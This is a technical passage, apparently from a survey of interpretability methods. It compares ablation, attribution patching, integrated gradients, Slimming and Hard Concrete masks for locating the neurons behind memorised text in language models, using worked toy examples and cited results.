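Zero-Out's scores also depend on the value that replaces the activation. Mean ablation substitutes the neuron's average activation, which keeps the constant contribution that zero ablation removes. *Resampling ablation* substitutes the neuron's activation on another, randomly chosen text and averages the resulting change in loss over several draws.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads, therefore treats a large effect under zero ablation only as evidence that complete removal does harm.

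The choice can separate neurons that Zero-Out treats as equal. In the original four-neuron example, suppose A's activation is 2 on half of all texts and 0 on the rest, while B's is 2 on every text.

| Replacement | Increase in loss for A | Increase in loss for B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Mean | 0.016 | 0 |
| Resampling, on average | 0.062 | 0 |

B never outputs zero, and all the damage from setting it to zero comes from removing something that is present on all text. Mean ablation sets A to 1, which A never outputs either. Resampling uses only values that the neuron does output, though their combination with the other neurons' activations may still be one that has never occurred in the model. Many feed-forward neurons are close to zero on most text, so zero is a fairly ordinary value for them. The choice of replacement value matters most for neurons that are usually active.

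Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt a model. It deletes information about the current input, and it may also insert misleading information, which they call *spoofing*. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage on average. On name-completion prompts like the one about Mary and John, this *optimal ablation* did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component. Most of the damage from zero ablation therefore came from the value zero, not from the missing information.

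They also measured how the choice of ablation method changes the ranking of components, using counterfactual ablation as the reference. Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's output with its output on a matching prompt that has different names, so it disturbs little besides the names. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a method ranked the components in the same order as the reference.

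| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.825 |
| Resampling | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 |

These figures are for attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks in the smallest GPT-2 model, so the disagreement may be smaller for single neurons. A memorised passage also has no obvious matching prompt, because changing a name in the prefix of a licence or a poem might stop the recitation altogether or make no difference.

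Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation because it changes the length of the running state more than the other two common ablation methods. When they zeroed one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, the correct token's score sometimes rose, even though the head had been adding to it.

Evidence from groups of neurons is more favourable to zero ablation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for domain-specific neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and repeated its ablations with zero, mean and counterfactual values. With all three, removing a domain's own neurons hurt performance in that domain more than removing other domains' neurons did. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) studied reward models, which score the answers of other models. It found that mean ablation of neurons gave more variable results than zero ablation,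 and therefore kept zero. Zero is evidently not the worst choice in every setting, but neither result shows that the ranking of individual neurons would stay the same if the replacement value changed.

### Estimating every removal at once

Gradients offer a much cheaper approximation to the loop. The gradient of the loss with respect to an activation is the rate at which the loss changes when that activation changes slightly. *Attribution patching* multiplies this rate by the full change that an ablation would make. Setting an activation to zero changes it by $-h_{i,t}$, so the estimate of the Zero-Out score is

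$$\hat{A}(i) = -\sum_t h_{i,t} \, \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{mem}}}{\partial h_{i,t}}$$

with the sum over all token positions. One forward pass gives all the activations, and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients, gives all the rates. Two passes thus replace half a million. For mean ablation, the neuron's average minus $h_{i,t}$ takes the place of $-h_{i,t}$.

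The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, which is not true for a memorised token. In the original example, with the margin at 6, the loss rises by only 0.0025 per unit of margin lost. Attribution patching therefore predicts that removing A will increase the loss by 0.0099, when the true increase is 0.124. For A and B together, it adds the two estimates and gets 0.02, less than a hundredth of the true 2.12. The flatness of the loss at high margins is called *saturation*, and memorised suffixes are especially prone to it because the model assigns their tokens such high probability.

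Saturation also distorts the ranking, since it affects confident tokens more than uncertain ones. Removing E, which supports a token with a margin of 2, actually raises the loss 1.5 times as much as removing A, but the estimated ratio is 12. Measuring the margin instead of the loss would avoid this in the toy model, where attribution patching then gives exactly 4 for A. In a real model, this would require choosing a rival for every token, and the strongest rival may change after the ablation.

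Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) showed in *AtP* that attribution patching can also fail inside the network. They replaced activations with those from a second prompt and compared the estimated effects with the true ones. Many of the important components that the estimates missed were in attention, where the weights that set how much one position draws on another had saturated. Recomputing those weights exactly fixed most of these errors.

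The plain estimate failed in a different way for feed-forward neurons, because a neuron's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers can have opposite signs and nearly cancel. A small error in either estimate can then make the predicted total far too small. To correct for this, Kramár and colleagues repeated the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaged the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about Barcelona and Spain, this gave much higher ranks to the most important neurons that the plain estimate had missed.

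Even without these corrections, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the other approximations they tried. They recommend using it as a first filter, then ablating the top-ranked components one by one to measure their true effects. Zero-Out could use the same shortcut. Ablation would reveal which neurons had been ranked too high, but it would miss those that saturation or cancellation had pushed far down the list. Integrated gradients, another response to saturation, adds up gradients at many points between zero and the neuron's actual activation.

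## Scoring neurons with integrated gradients

Because of saturation, a gradient measured when the model is already confident makes every neuron look unimportant. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient over many points between zero and the actual activation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to trace a network's output back to its inputs, such as the pixels of an image, and later researchers applied it to neurons. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, it found planted sequences about as well as Zero-Out did and took less than a tenth of the time.

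Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function of one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so multiplying the gradient by $x$ gives $x$ a score of 0, even though $x$ caused the entire rise. From 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying this average by $x = 2$ gives 1, which equals the function's total rise.

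### From one gradient to an average

Chang and colleagues apply the method to one layer and one suffix token at a time. Let $h_t$ be the vector of all the layer's activations at the position where the model predicts $s_t$. They multiply the whole vector by a number $\alpha$, run the rest of the model and read off $P(\alpha h_t)$, the probability of the correct token. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the layer goes from switched off to its normal state. The score of neuron $i$ at this position is its activation times its average gradient along the way:

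$$\mathrm{IG}_i(h_t) = h_{i,t} \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial P(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|_{z = \alpha h_t} d\alpha$$

Averaging over the suffix gives the attribution score:

$$A(i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{IG}_i(h_t)$$

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(h_t) \approx \frac{h_{i,t}}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial P(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|_{z = \frac{k}{m} h_t}$$

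Each backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons in the layer. The layer's activations at earlier positions keep their normal values, so the score, unlike Zero-Out's, leaves out most of what a neuron does on the prefix.

If the four neurons of the running example share a layer, scaling them together raises the margin from −3 to 6 and the probability of the correct token from 0.047 to 0.998. A contributes 4 of the 9-point increase in the margin, so integrated gradients attributes four ninths of the rise in probability to A.

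| Neuron | Contribution to the margin | Gradient at full activation, times activation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.010 | 0.422 |
| B | 4 | 0.010 | 0.422 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.002 | 0.106 |

Both scores rank the neurons in the same order here because only one token is involved, but their rankings can differ over a whole suffix. An example is neuron E from the discussion of Zero-Out, whose removal lowers another token's margin from 2 to 1. If no other neuron in its layer affects that token, the gradient at full activation gives E a score of 0.105, ten times A's. Zero-Out also ranked E above A. Integrated gradients gives E 0.150, well below A's 0.422, because it scales the whole layer and so switches off A and B together, which Zero-Out never does.

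With 20 steps, the sum gives A 0.418 instead of 0.422, and every other score is also about 1% too low. Chang and colleagues tried between 20 and 300 steps, saw no improvement, and kept 20. This may be because an error that shrinks all scores by the same proportion doesn't change the ranking. Sundararajan and colleagues usually found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5% of the integral, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system whose output was highly non-linear.

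More steps would also have taken much longer. With 20 steps, each passage required about 31,000 gradient calculations for Pythia-6.9B (32 layers × 48 suffix tokens × 20 steps), which took around 43 minutes on one graphics card. At the same speed, 300 steps would take almost 11 hours, longer than Zero-Out. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* also cites the amount of computation as a reason why integrated gradients is hard to apply to models with millions of neurons.

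### Dividing up a layer's effect

The scores in a layer always add up to the change in probability between switching the layer off at that position and leaving it intact:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(h_t) = P(h_t) - P(0)$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property *completeness*. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the rates of change along a path gives the total change. In the example, the four scores add up to 0.950, which is the difference between 0.998 and 0.047 before those two values were rounded. Completeness also provides a check on the approximation, because if the scores don't add up to roughly the right total, there are too few steps.

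This gives the scores a meaning that scores from Activations lack. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains each score as a contribution to a portion of the total change, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) bases the interpretation of a score's size and sign on completeness. A neuron with a score of 0.4 accounts for twice as much of the layer's effect as one with 0.2, and a neuron with a negative score lowers the probability of the correct token. However, the total can hide large opposing effects. A layer whose removal changes the probability by only 0.02 may contain neurons that add 0.60 and others that subtract 0.58.

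Scores from different layers are shares of different totals. Suppose A and C are in one layer, B and D are in a later one, and their contributions to the margin still add up. Switching off the first layer lowers the margin from 6 to 2, and switching off the second lowers it from 6 to 1.

| Neuron | Score with all four in one layer | Score with A and C in one layer, B and D in the next |
|---|---|---|
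| A | 0.422 | 0.117 |
| B | 0.422 | 0.213 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.106 | 0.053 |

A and B contribute as much as before, but B now scores almost twice as high as A, only because it shares a layer with D. Both scores are much lower than before, because when one neuron's layer is off, the other can now compensate. Integrated gradients therefore detects redundancy between neurons in the same layer but largely misses it between layers. In the second arrangement, the scores of A and B add up to 0.330, while removing both neurons would lower the probability by 0.878.

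Chang and colleagues select a fixed quota of neurons from each layer, so their main results don't depend on comparing scores between layers. But if removing a layer hardly changes the prediction, the ranking within that layer may depend on very small differences in score.

### The baseline, the path and the target

Zero is one choice of starting point. With a general baseline $h'$, the formula becomes

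$$\mathrm{IG}_i(h_t) = (h_{i,t} - h'_i) \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial P(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|_{z = h' + \alpha(h_t - h')} d\alpha$$

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives the output being explained a score near zero. A black image usually meets both conditions for an image classifier. For text models, they used input vectors of zeros, which match no real word but work in practice. The researchers suggest this is because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

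Setting all of a transformer layer's activations to zero may fail both tests. The correct token can remain quite probable because the other layers are still running. As with ablation, zero is also not neutral for a neuron that is active on all text. If B has an activation of 2 everywhere and C an activation of 3, while A and D are normally inactive, using average activations as the baseline lowers B's score from 0.422 to 0 and A's to 0.213. B deserves credit if the question is what the model needs to recite the passage, but not if it is what the model does differently on that passage. A zero baseline at least matches the deletion test, which also sets activations to zero.

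The choice of path also affects the scores. Every path from the baseline to the actual activations gives the same total, but different paths can divide it differently among the neurons. Switching the neurons on one at a time, with A first and B second, would give A 0.684 and B 0.262. Switching on B first and A second would swap these scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with the same role and the same values. Shapley values, which average over all orders, also give such inputs equal scores. They give A and B 0.437 each and D 0.075, so two reasonable methods can assign different scores to the same neuron.

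They can also disagree completely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. On the straight path from zero, $x_1$ is always smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley method gives each input half. If these were two neurons, setting either one to zero would destroy the output, but integrated gradients would rank one at the top and the other near the bottom. The straight path also passes through states in which a whole layer runs at, say, 30% of its normal strength. The model may never have encountered such states in training, so the gradients there need not reflect how the layer normally works.

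Chang and colleagues also measure the probability of the correct token here, whereas Zero-Out and the two masking methods use the memorisation loss. This doesn't affect the ranking in the one-token example, but over a suffix it changes how much each token counts. Suppose switching off a layer lowers one token's probability from 0.99 to 0.5 and another's from 0.99 to 0.0001. The second token counts about twice as much as the first if we measure probability, but over 13 times as much if we measure loss. Probability seems to suit greedy recitation better, because a correct token that is no longer the most likely breaks the passage however far its probability falls. But because the methods use different targets, differences between their results partly reflect what each one measures.

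### Knowledge neurons and privacy neurons

This use of the method comes from Dai and colleagues' work on facts in BERT. For each fact, they built several prompts from PARAREL, an expert-curated set of templates that phrase the same relation in different ways, and scored the neurons at the position of the missing word. For each prompt, they kept neurons with at least 20% of the highest score, then discarded those shared by too few prompts. They intended the second step to remove neurons that support the answer through grammar or vocabulary rather than through the fact.

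The formula printed by Dai and colleagues varies one neuron at a time and leaves the others at their normal values. The integral then equals the drop in probability when that neuron alone is set to zero, so this is Zero-Out with probability in place of loss, and A would score 0.117. Following the formula literally would require over 6 million gradients for a fact with nine prompts, but they report an average time of 13.3 seconds. They presumably scaled whole layers, as Chang and colleagues did when they followed the code in *knowledge neurons*, a library that applies the method to GPT-2 as well as BERT.

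Dai and colleagues used a single cut-off for the whole network, which requires comparing scores between layers. Most of the neurons they found were in the top layers. The method may partly explain this, because fewer layers remain to compensate for a change near the top.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, as described earlier, and doubling their activations raised it by 31% on average. The neurons were also fairly specific. Each fact had roughly four, and two facts about different relations shared an average of 0.09 neurons, compared with 1.92 when neurons were chosen by activation. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23, so some neurons are probably specific to the relation rather than the individual fact.

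Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to private text in *DEPN*, the closest precedent for using it on memorised sequences. They trained BERT further on emails from the energy company Enron and looked for "privacy neurons" associated with phone numbers, names and whole sentences. Dai and colleagues had predicted a single missing word, but a phone number spans several tokens, so Wu and colleagues used the probability of the whole private text, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

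That product is a poor target for a long text. If each of 48 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the product is only 0.006, so almost all of the rise comes at the end of the path. The printed formula for the final score avoids this problem, apparently by accident, because it divides each token's gradient by that token's probability and adds up the results. This sum is the gradient of the logarithm of the product, so in effect they used something close to the memorisation loss.

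To remove many items at once, they let each private text vote for its highest-scoring neurons and set the winners to zero. In the 12-layer version of BERT, this meant 200 neurons, about 0.5% of the total. They measured the risk to phone numbers by *exposure*, which depends on where the true number $c$ ranks among all possible numbers $\mathcal{R}$ when the model orders them by probability:

$$\text{exposure}(c) = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \text{rank}(c)$$

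Each unit of exposure lost doubles the number's rank. Average exposure over 20 phone numbers fell from 15.74 to 9.78, which puts a typical number about 60 times further down the list. A BERT model that had never seen the emails scored 1.58, so the edited model still ranked the true numbers much higher than a model without that training. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose only from 3.07 to 3.11 on other Enron emails.

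The test on 100 randomly chosen sentences is closer to Chang and colleagues' task. Perplexity on those sentences rose from 2.30 to 3.67, compared with 10.05 for the model without the emails, although that model also hasn't learned how Enron's staff generally wrote. Wu and colleagues removed a shared set of neurons for a whole batch of texts, so their results provide little evidence about whether one sentence has neurons of its own.

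### Do the neurons hold knowledge?

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar instead of facts. They gave BERT sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" had to agree with a noun. The search found one neuron for the plural, which it identified for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and another for the singular, which it identified for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that". These grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the fact neurons and about as concentrated.

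Switching off the plural neuron made other plural words less likely, including "two", "both" and "several", which had not been used to find it. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which mostly appears with plural nouns but is not grammatically plural, since English allows "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

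They also found that the edits seldom changed the model's choice. In the most affected of four grammar tests, switching off the located neurons reduced how often the model preferred the correct word from 100% to 94.8% of sentences. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which edits based on knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. ROME, another editing method, changed individual answers far more reliably, but the changes did not carry over to related statements. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

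The existence of grammar neurons supports this argument less than the small effect on the model's choices does. Integrated gradients gives credit to any neuron that raises the probability of the chosen word, so it should find grammar neurons when the task is grammar, and finding them doesn't rule out neurons for facts. Dai and colleagues did get larger effects on the model's predictions by rewriting the output vectors of about four neurons per fact, subtracting the old answer's vector and adding eight times the new one's. The top prediction changed for 48.5% of facts and became the intended new answer for 34.4%, compared with 4.7% and 0% for random neurons. However, adding a large vector for a new answer could work through any neuron active on the prompt, whether or not it held the old fact.

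More recent evidence gives the memory view some indirect support. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked which components two language models relied on during further training, and found that feed-forward components changed much less than attention. They connect this to earlier work that places knowledge in feed-forward layers and skills in attention. But they studied entire weight matrices, so the result doesn't show that a few neurons hold a particular fact.

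Much of the objection matters less for memorised sequences. Recitation need not survive a paraphrase or work in reverse, and "token expression pattern" fairly describes a memorised licence or poem. But specificity is a bigger problem. If the licence contains the word "these", a plural neuron can get credit for helping to predict it, just as a neuron specific to the licence would. Dai and colleagues could try to filter out such neurons by comparing prompts that express the same fact in different words. A memorised passage has no equivalent set of prompts, because rewording the prefix may stop the recitation, and Chang and colleagues rank neurons without a filter like this.

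## Learning a sparse mask with Slimming

Slimming learns a separate scaling factor for each neuron, in all layers together, to find a small set of neurons with which the model can still predict the suffix. Integrated gradients instead scales all the neurons in a layer by the same factor. For Pythia-6.9B, Slimming took about 12 seconds per passage, compared with 43 minutes for integrated gradients.

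### From pruning to locating

The idea comes from pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller and faster. Liu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*, applied it to image classifiers. They multiplied the output of each channel by a scaling factor $\gamma$ and trained these factors together with the network's weights $W$ to minimise

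$$\sum_{(x,y)} l(f(x, W), y) + \lambda \sum_{\gamma} |\gamma|$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of the factors' absolute values multiplied by $\lambda$, which sets the penalty's strength. The penalty pushes every factor towards zero at the same constant rate, so a factor stays large only if its channel reduces the training loss enough to offset the penalty. Liu and colleagues then removed the channels with the smallest factors and trained the remaining network a little further. In one classifier, removing 70% of the channels cut the number of weights from 20 million to 2.3 million, and the error rate fell slightly from 6.34% to 6.20%.

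A channel with a small factor can still be important, because the network can shrink the factor and enlarge the neighbouring weights to compensate. Liu and colleagues therefore used the factors already in batch normalisation, which brings each channel to a standard size before multiplying it by its factor, so larger weights before the normalisation can't compensate for a small factor.

Transformers generally don't use batch normalisation, so *EarlyBERT* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) instead attached a learnable coefficient to every attention head and feed-forward neuron in BERT and trained the coefficients and weights together. The aim was to find a smaller network early in training, and doing so saved 35–45% of the training time with a small loss of accuracy. But a neuron's output vector could still grow while its coefficient shrank.

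Chang and colleagues closed this loophole by freezing the weights. They replace each activation $h_i$ with $m_i h_i$, where $m_i$ is a multiplier between 0 and 1, and minimise

$$\ell_{\text{mem}}(p, s) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

over the multipliers of all neurons in all layers. For Pythia-6.9B this leaves about half a million numbers to train instead of 6.9 billion.

Even with the weights frozen, layer normalisation can compensate for a removed neuron by scaling up the remaining signal, as it does in self-repair. In a real transformer, switching off C could therefore raise the probability of the correct token, and a low multiplier may partly reflect this.

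### Training the mask

Every multiplier starts at 1, which gives the intact model. At each step, the program runs the model over the passage with teacher forcing, computes the gradient of the loss for every multiplier in one backward pass, and adjusts them all. With plain gradient descent and a step size $\eta$, the update is

$$m_i \leftarrow \text{clip}\left(m_i - \eta\left(\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{mem}}}{\partial m_i} + \lambda\right)\right)$$

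where clip sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The final value of $m_i$ is the neuron's attribution score.

At the first step, $-\partial \ell_{\text{mem}} / \partial m_i$ is exactly the attribution patching estimate of the neuron's Zero-Out score, so Slimming starts with the same saturation problem. With $\lambda = 0.1$ in the four-neuron example, A's estimate is 0.0099, about a tenth of the penalty, so A initially shrinks almost as fast as the irrelevant C. But as the penalty shrinks the multipliers, the margin falls and the loss becomes steeper, which moves the model out of the flat region where gradients are uninformative.

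| Neuron | Multiplier at the start | When A and B are lowest | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| B | 1 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| C | 1 | 0.47 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.54 | 0 |

A and B fall to 0.77 while D still supplies part of the margin, then recover as D's multiplier goes to zero. They settle where the benefit of increasing either multiplier equals the penalty:

$$4(1 - P) = 0.1$$

This gives a probability of 0.975 and a margin of 3.66. The rest of the network puts the rival token 3 ahead, so A and B must contribute 6.66 together. Each contributes 4 at full strength, so their multipliers must add up to about 1.67. D contributes only 1 at full strength, so its benefit at this point is 0.025, which is too small to offset the penalty.

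A and B end with equal mask values only because they started with equal values. Any other two values that sum to 1.67, with neither above 1, such as 1 for A and 0.67 for B, would give the same margin and penalty, so the score cannot rank the two neurons.

Statisticians know this problem from the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) shows that a lasso problem has either one solution or infinitely many, and that all solutions make the same predictions and have the same total penalty. In an example with ten variables and five observations, two algorithms found different solutions. One gave the fourth variable a coefficient of 0.497 and the other gave it zero, so whether the variable looked important depended on the algorithm.

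Exact ties should be rare. Tibshirani also shows that the lasso solution is almost certainly unique when the variables come from a continuous distribution, even with more variables than observations. Neurons in a transformer are similarly unlikely to make exactly equal contributions, although a transformer is not a linear regression. When contributions are nearly tied, the score can exaggerate small differences. If B contributed 3.9 to the margin instead of 4, the best mask would have A at 1 and B at 0.68.

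Training would also approach that mask very slowly. With plain gradient descent, A and B would take about ten times as many steps to separate fully as D takes to reach zero. If training stopped earlier, the scores of A and B would still be close together. This may be one reason Chang and colleagues found Slimming sensitive to its settings, which include $\lambda$, the learning rate and the length of training. They chose the settings for each model by testing them on five memorised sequences.

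### Neurons that act together

Slimming and Hard Concrete found planted sequences and erased memorised ones more effectively than the other three methods. Chang and colleagues believe this is because they mask many neurons at once, while the others consider each neuron individually. That is true of Zero-Out, but integrated gradients processes all the neurons in a layer together, one layer at a time. It also measures probability instead of loss, so joint training is a plausible but unestablished explanation.

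The earlier example, in which Zero-Out wrongly ranked neurons E and F above A and B, shows how joint training can help. Suppose the suffix has three tokens, one supported by A and B together, one by E and one by F, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Slimming then reduces E and F to zero and leaves A and B at 0.69 each. It ranks A and B correctly because it has also reduced them, so the first token is no longer so far ahead that the loss barely responds to changes in A and B.

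Joint training does not solve the problem of backup neurons, however. In the example where B fires only when A is off, Zero-Out gave both neurons a score of zero. Slimming improves on this by finding one of them. The best mask for $\lambda = 0.1$ keeps D and one of the pair, say A, at 1, and gives B a score of zero because B is unnecessary while A is available. But if an engineer removes A and D from the intact model, B takes over and the correct token still wins by 1.

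Another drawback of joint training is that each score depends on which other neurons are in the mask. When Chang and colleagues removed neurons from only one layer at a time, they could reuse the existing scores from Activations, Zero-Out and integrated gradients. They left Slimming out of this experiment because it would have needed a new mask for every layer.

### Fractional multipliers

A multiplier can end up anywhere between 0 and 1, but the deletion test sets the located neurons to zero and leaves the others at full strength. Slimming therefore minimises the loss of a different model from the one being tested. Chang and colleagues point out this mismatch, and Hard Concrete is designed to reduce it by pushing the multipliers towards 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues did not have this problem because the channels they kept retained their learned factors, and further training could repair any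 damage from removing the others.

The mismatch can affect the ranking. In the three-token example, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.03 raises the multipliers of E and F from 0 to 1, while those of A and B rise only to 0.85. E and F now rank above A and B, as they did under Zero-Out. A and B are strong enough to support their token without their full activation, so the penalty lowers their multipliers. E and F are weak, and the model needs their full contribution. The score measures how much of a neuron's normal activation the mask keeps, not how much the neuron matters. If the multipliers could only be 0 or 1, this value of $\lambda$ would keep all four neurons at 1, and they would tie.

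The L1 penalty also does little to discourage partial use of many neurons. Two neurons at half strength incur the same penalty as one at full strength. In the original one-token example, raising $\lambda$ to 1 reduces the combined strength of A and B to 1.02. Training would leave each at about 0.51, even though A alone at full strength would be almost as good and would give a shorter list of neurons.

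One possible remedy is a penalty that rises quickly near zero and then levels off. If each neuron's penalty were the square root of its multiplier, two neurons at half strength would have a total penalty of 1.41, while one at full strength would have a penalty of 1. *Improving Network Slimming with Nonconvex Regularization* (2020) tests several penalties of this kind on image classifiers. One of them compressed a network more than a Bayesian version of slimming did, without loss of accuracy. But such penalties can create several minima, so which neurons training selects may depend more on its starting point.

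In Slimming, $\lambda$ controls how many neurons the mask keeps, but the comparison always selects the same number from each layer, such as 82 in Pythia-6.9B. If 200 neurons in a layer finish with a multiplier of exactly 1, they are tied, and the scores can't determine which 82 to select. If only 30 finish above zero, the other 52 selected are neurons that the mask has switched off.

### Enough for one passage

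Slimming searches for neurons that are *sufficient* for the passage while attention and the rest of the model work normally. Removing those neurons tests whether they are necessary, which is a different property, as the backup example shows. The neurons also may not be specific to the passage, because the training objective includes only that passage.

For pruning, Liu and colleagues trained their factors on an entire dataset, so a channel with a small factor contributed little to the task as a whole. Chang and colleagues train the multipliers on a single passage. A low multiplier therefore shows at most that the model can do without the neuron on that passage. A high one doesn't show that the neuron matters only there, since the mask may well have to keep neurons that support English grammar in general.

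Scores based on removing one neuron have the same weakness, but searching for a sufficient set could make it worse. Suppose 100 neurons can each do the same routine job, such as signalling that a sentence has ended. Removing any one of them has almost no effect, so Zero-Out gives them all low scores. If the passage depends on that job, Slimming has to keep at least one of them, and that neuron could score as high as one that responds only to this passage.

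Evidence from a related method points to this problem. In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) trained masks over individual weights to find a small subnetwork that could reproduce memorised text, then removed that subnetwork. One of their test models was a four-layer transformer that continued number sequences and had also memorised some with a planted trigger. Removing the weights reduced the share of triggered sequences that the model reproduced from 99.5% to 1.1%, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary sequences from 97% to 62%. Sakarvadia and colleagues concluded that the method did not reliably distinguish weights that also served other purposes, and they developed a second version that adds ordinary text to the objective.

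## Learning near-binary masks with Hard Concrete

Like Slimming, Hard Concrete trains one multiplier per neuron while the model's weights stay frozen. It pushes each multiplier towards exactly 0 or 1, which avoids most of the fractional values that Slimming produces. It took about a minute per passage for Pythia-6.9B, five times as long as Slimming but far less time than integrated gradients.

### Why an on/off mask is hard to train

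If each multiplier $m_i$ had to be 0 or 1, the natural objective would charge a fixed price $\lambda$ for every neuron left on:

$$\ell_{\text{mem}}(p, s) + \lambda \sum_i \mathbb{1}[m_i \neq 0]$$

The sum counts the neurons in use, a quantity called the L0 norm. Gradient descent can't minimise this objective directly, because it works by small changes and a multiplier with only two allowed values can't change by a small amount. Allowing values in between doesn't help with the penalty, because the count is the same for 0.9 as for 0.1. Its gradient is therefore zero everywhere except at 0, where the count jumps. Trying every mask is also infeasible. Four neurons have 16 possible masks, but the number of possible masks for Pythia-6.9B's half a million neurons has about 158,000 digits.

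Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, tackled this problem to prune image classifiers. They first made the mask random, so that each neuron is on with some probability, which training adjusts. The expected number of neurons in use is the sum of these probabilities, so it changes smoothly with them. The expected loss also changes smoothly, but a program can only estimate it by drawing masks. A draw of 1 usually stays 1 when its probability changes slightly, so the backward pass still gives no gradient.

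Earlier methods for learning on/off masks each have a drawback. REINFORCE estimates the gradient from the losses of many sampled masks, but the estimates are very noisy. The *straight-through estimator* rounds each multiplier to 0 or 1 in the forward pass and ignores the rounding in the backward pass, which biases the gradient. The *concrete distribution* replaces the on/off draw with a continuous random value between 0 and 1, but the value never reaches 0, so no neuron is fully off during training.

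### From random noise to exact zeros and ones

Hard Concrete starts from the concrete distribution and adds two steps, a stretch and a clip. For each neuron, the program draws a number $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s_i = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{u_i}{1-u_i} + \theta_i\right)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\theta_i$ is the one number that training learns for this neuron. (Both papers write it as the logarithm of a positive parameter.) The temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the results crowd towards the two ends. The program then stretches the result from the range 0 to 1 to the range −0.1 to 1.1,

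$$\bar{s}_i = 1.2\, s_i - 0.1$$

and clips it:

$$m_i = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}_i))$$

With $\theta_i = 0$ and $\beta = 2/3$, five draws of the noise give these multipliers:

| Noise $u_i$ | After the sigmoid | After stretching | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.781 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

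A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, but the stretch extends its range below 0 and above 1. Clipping the stretched values to between 0 and 1 then turns any $s_i$ below 1/12 into exactly 0 and any $s_i$ above 11/12 into exactly 1.

The procedure still yields gradients because all the randomness is in $u_i$, which doesn't depend on $\theta_i$. Once the program has drawn $u_i$, a multiplier between 0 and 1 is a smooth function of $\theta_i$, so the backward pass can differentiate it. A clipped multiplier passes back no gradient from the memorisation loss on that step. But the program can draw new noise at the next step, so a neuron that is usually off occasionally gets a nonzero multiplier, and training can turn it back on if that lowers the loss. Without the noise, a neuron clipped to zero would stay at zero.

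*The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes training as moving only the position of the distribution, while the temperature and the two stretch limits stay fixed and determine its shape. Lower temperatures bring the draws closer to on/off switching but leave fewer of them with a gradient. When $\theta_i = 0$, 83% of draws fall strictly between 0 and 1 at a temperature of 1, 66% at 2/3 and 12% at 0.1. Louizos and colleagues used 2/3 throughout, while Chang and colleagues tuned the temperature for each model.

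### Paying for each open neuron

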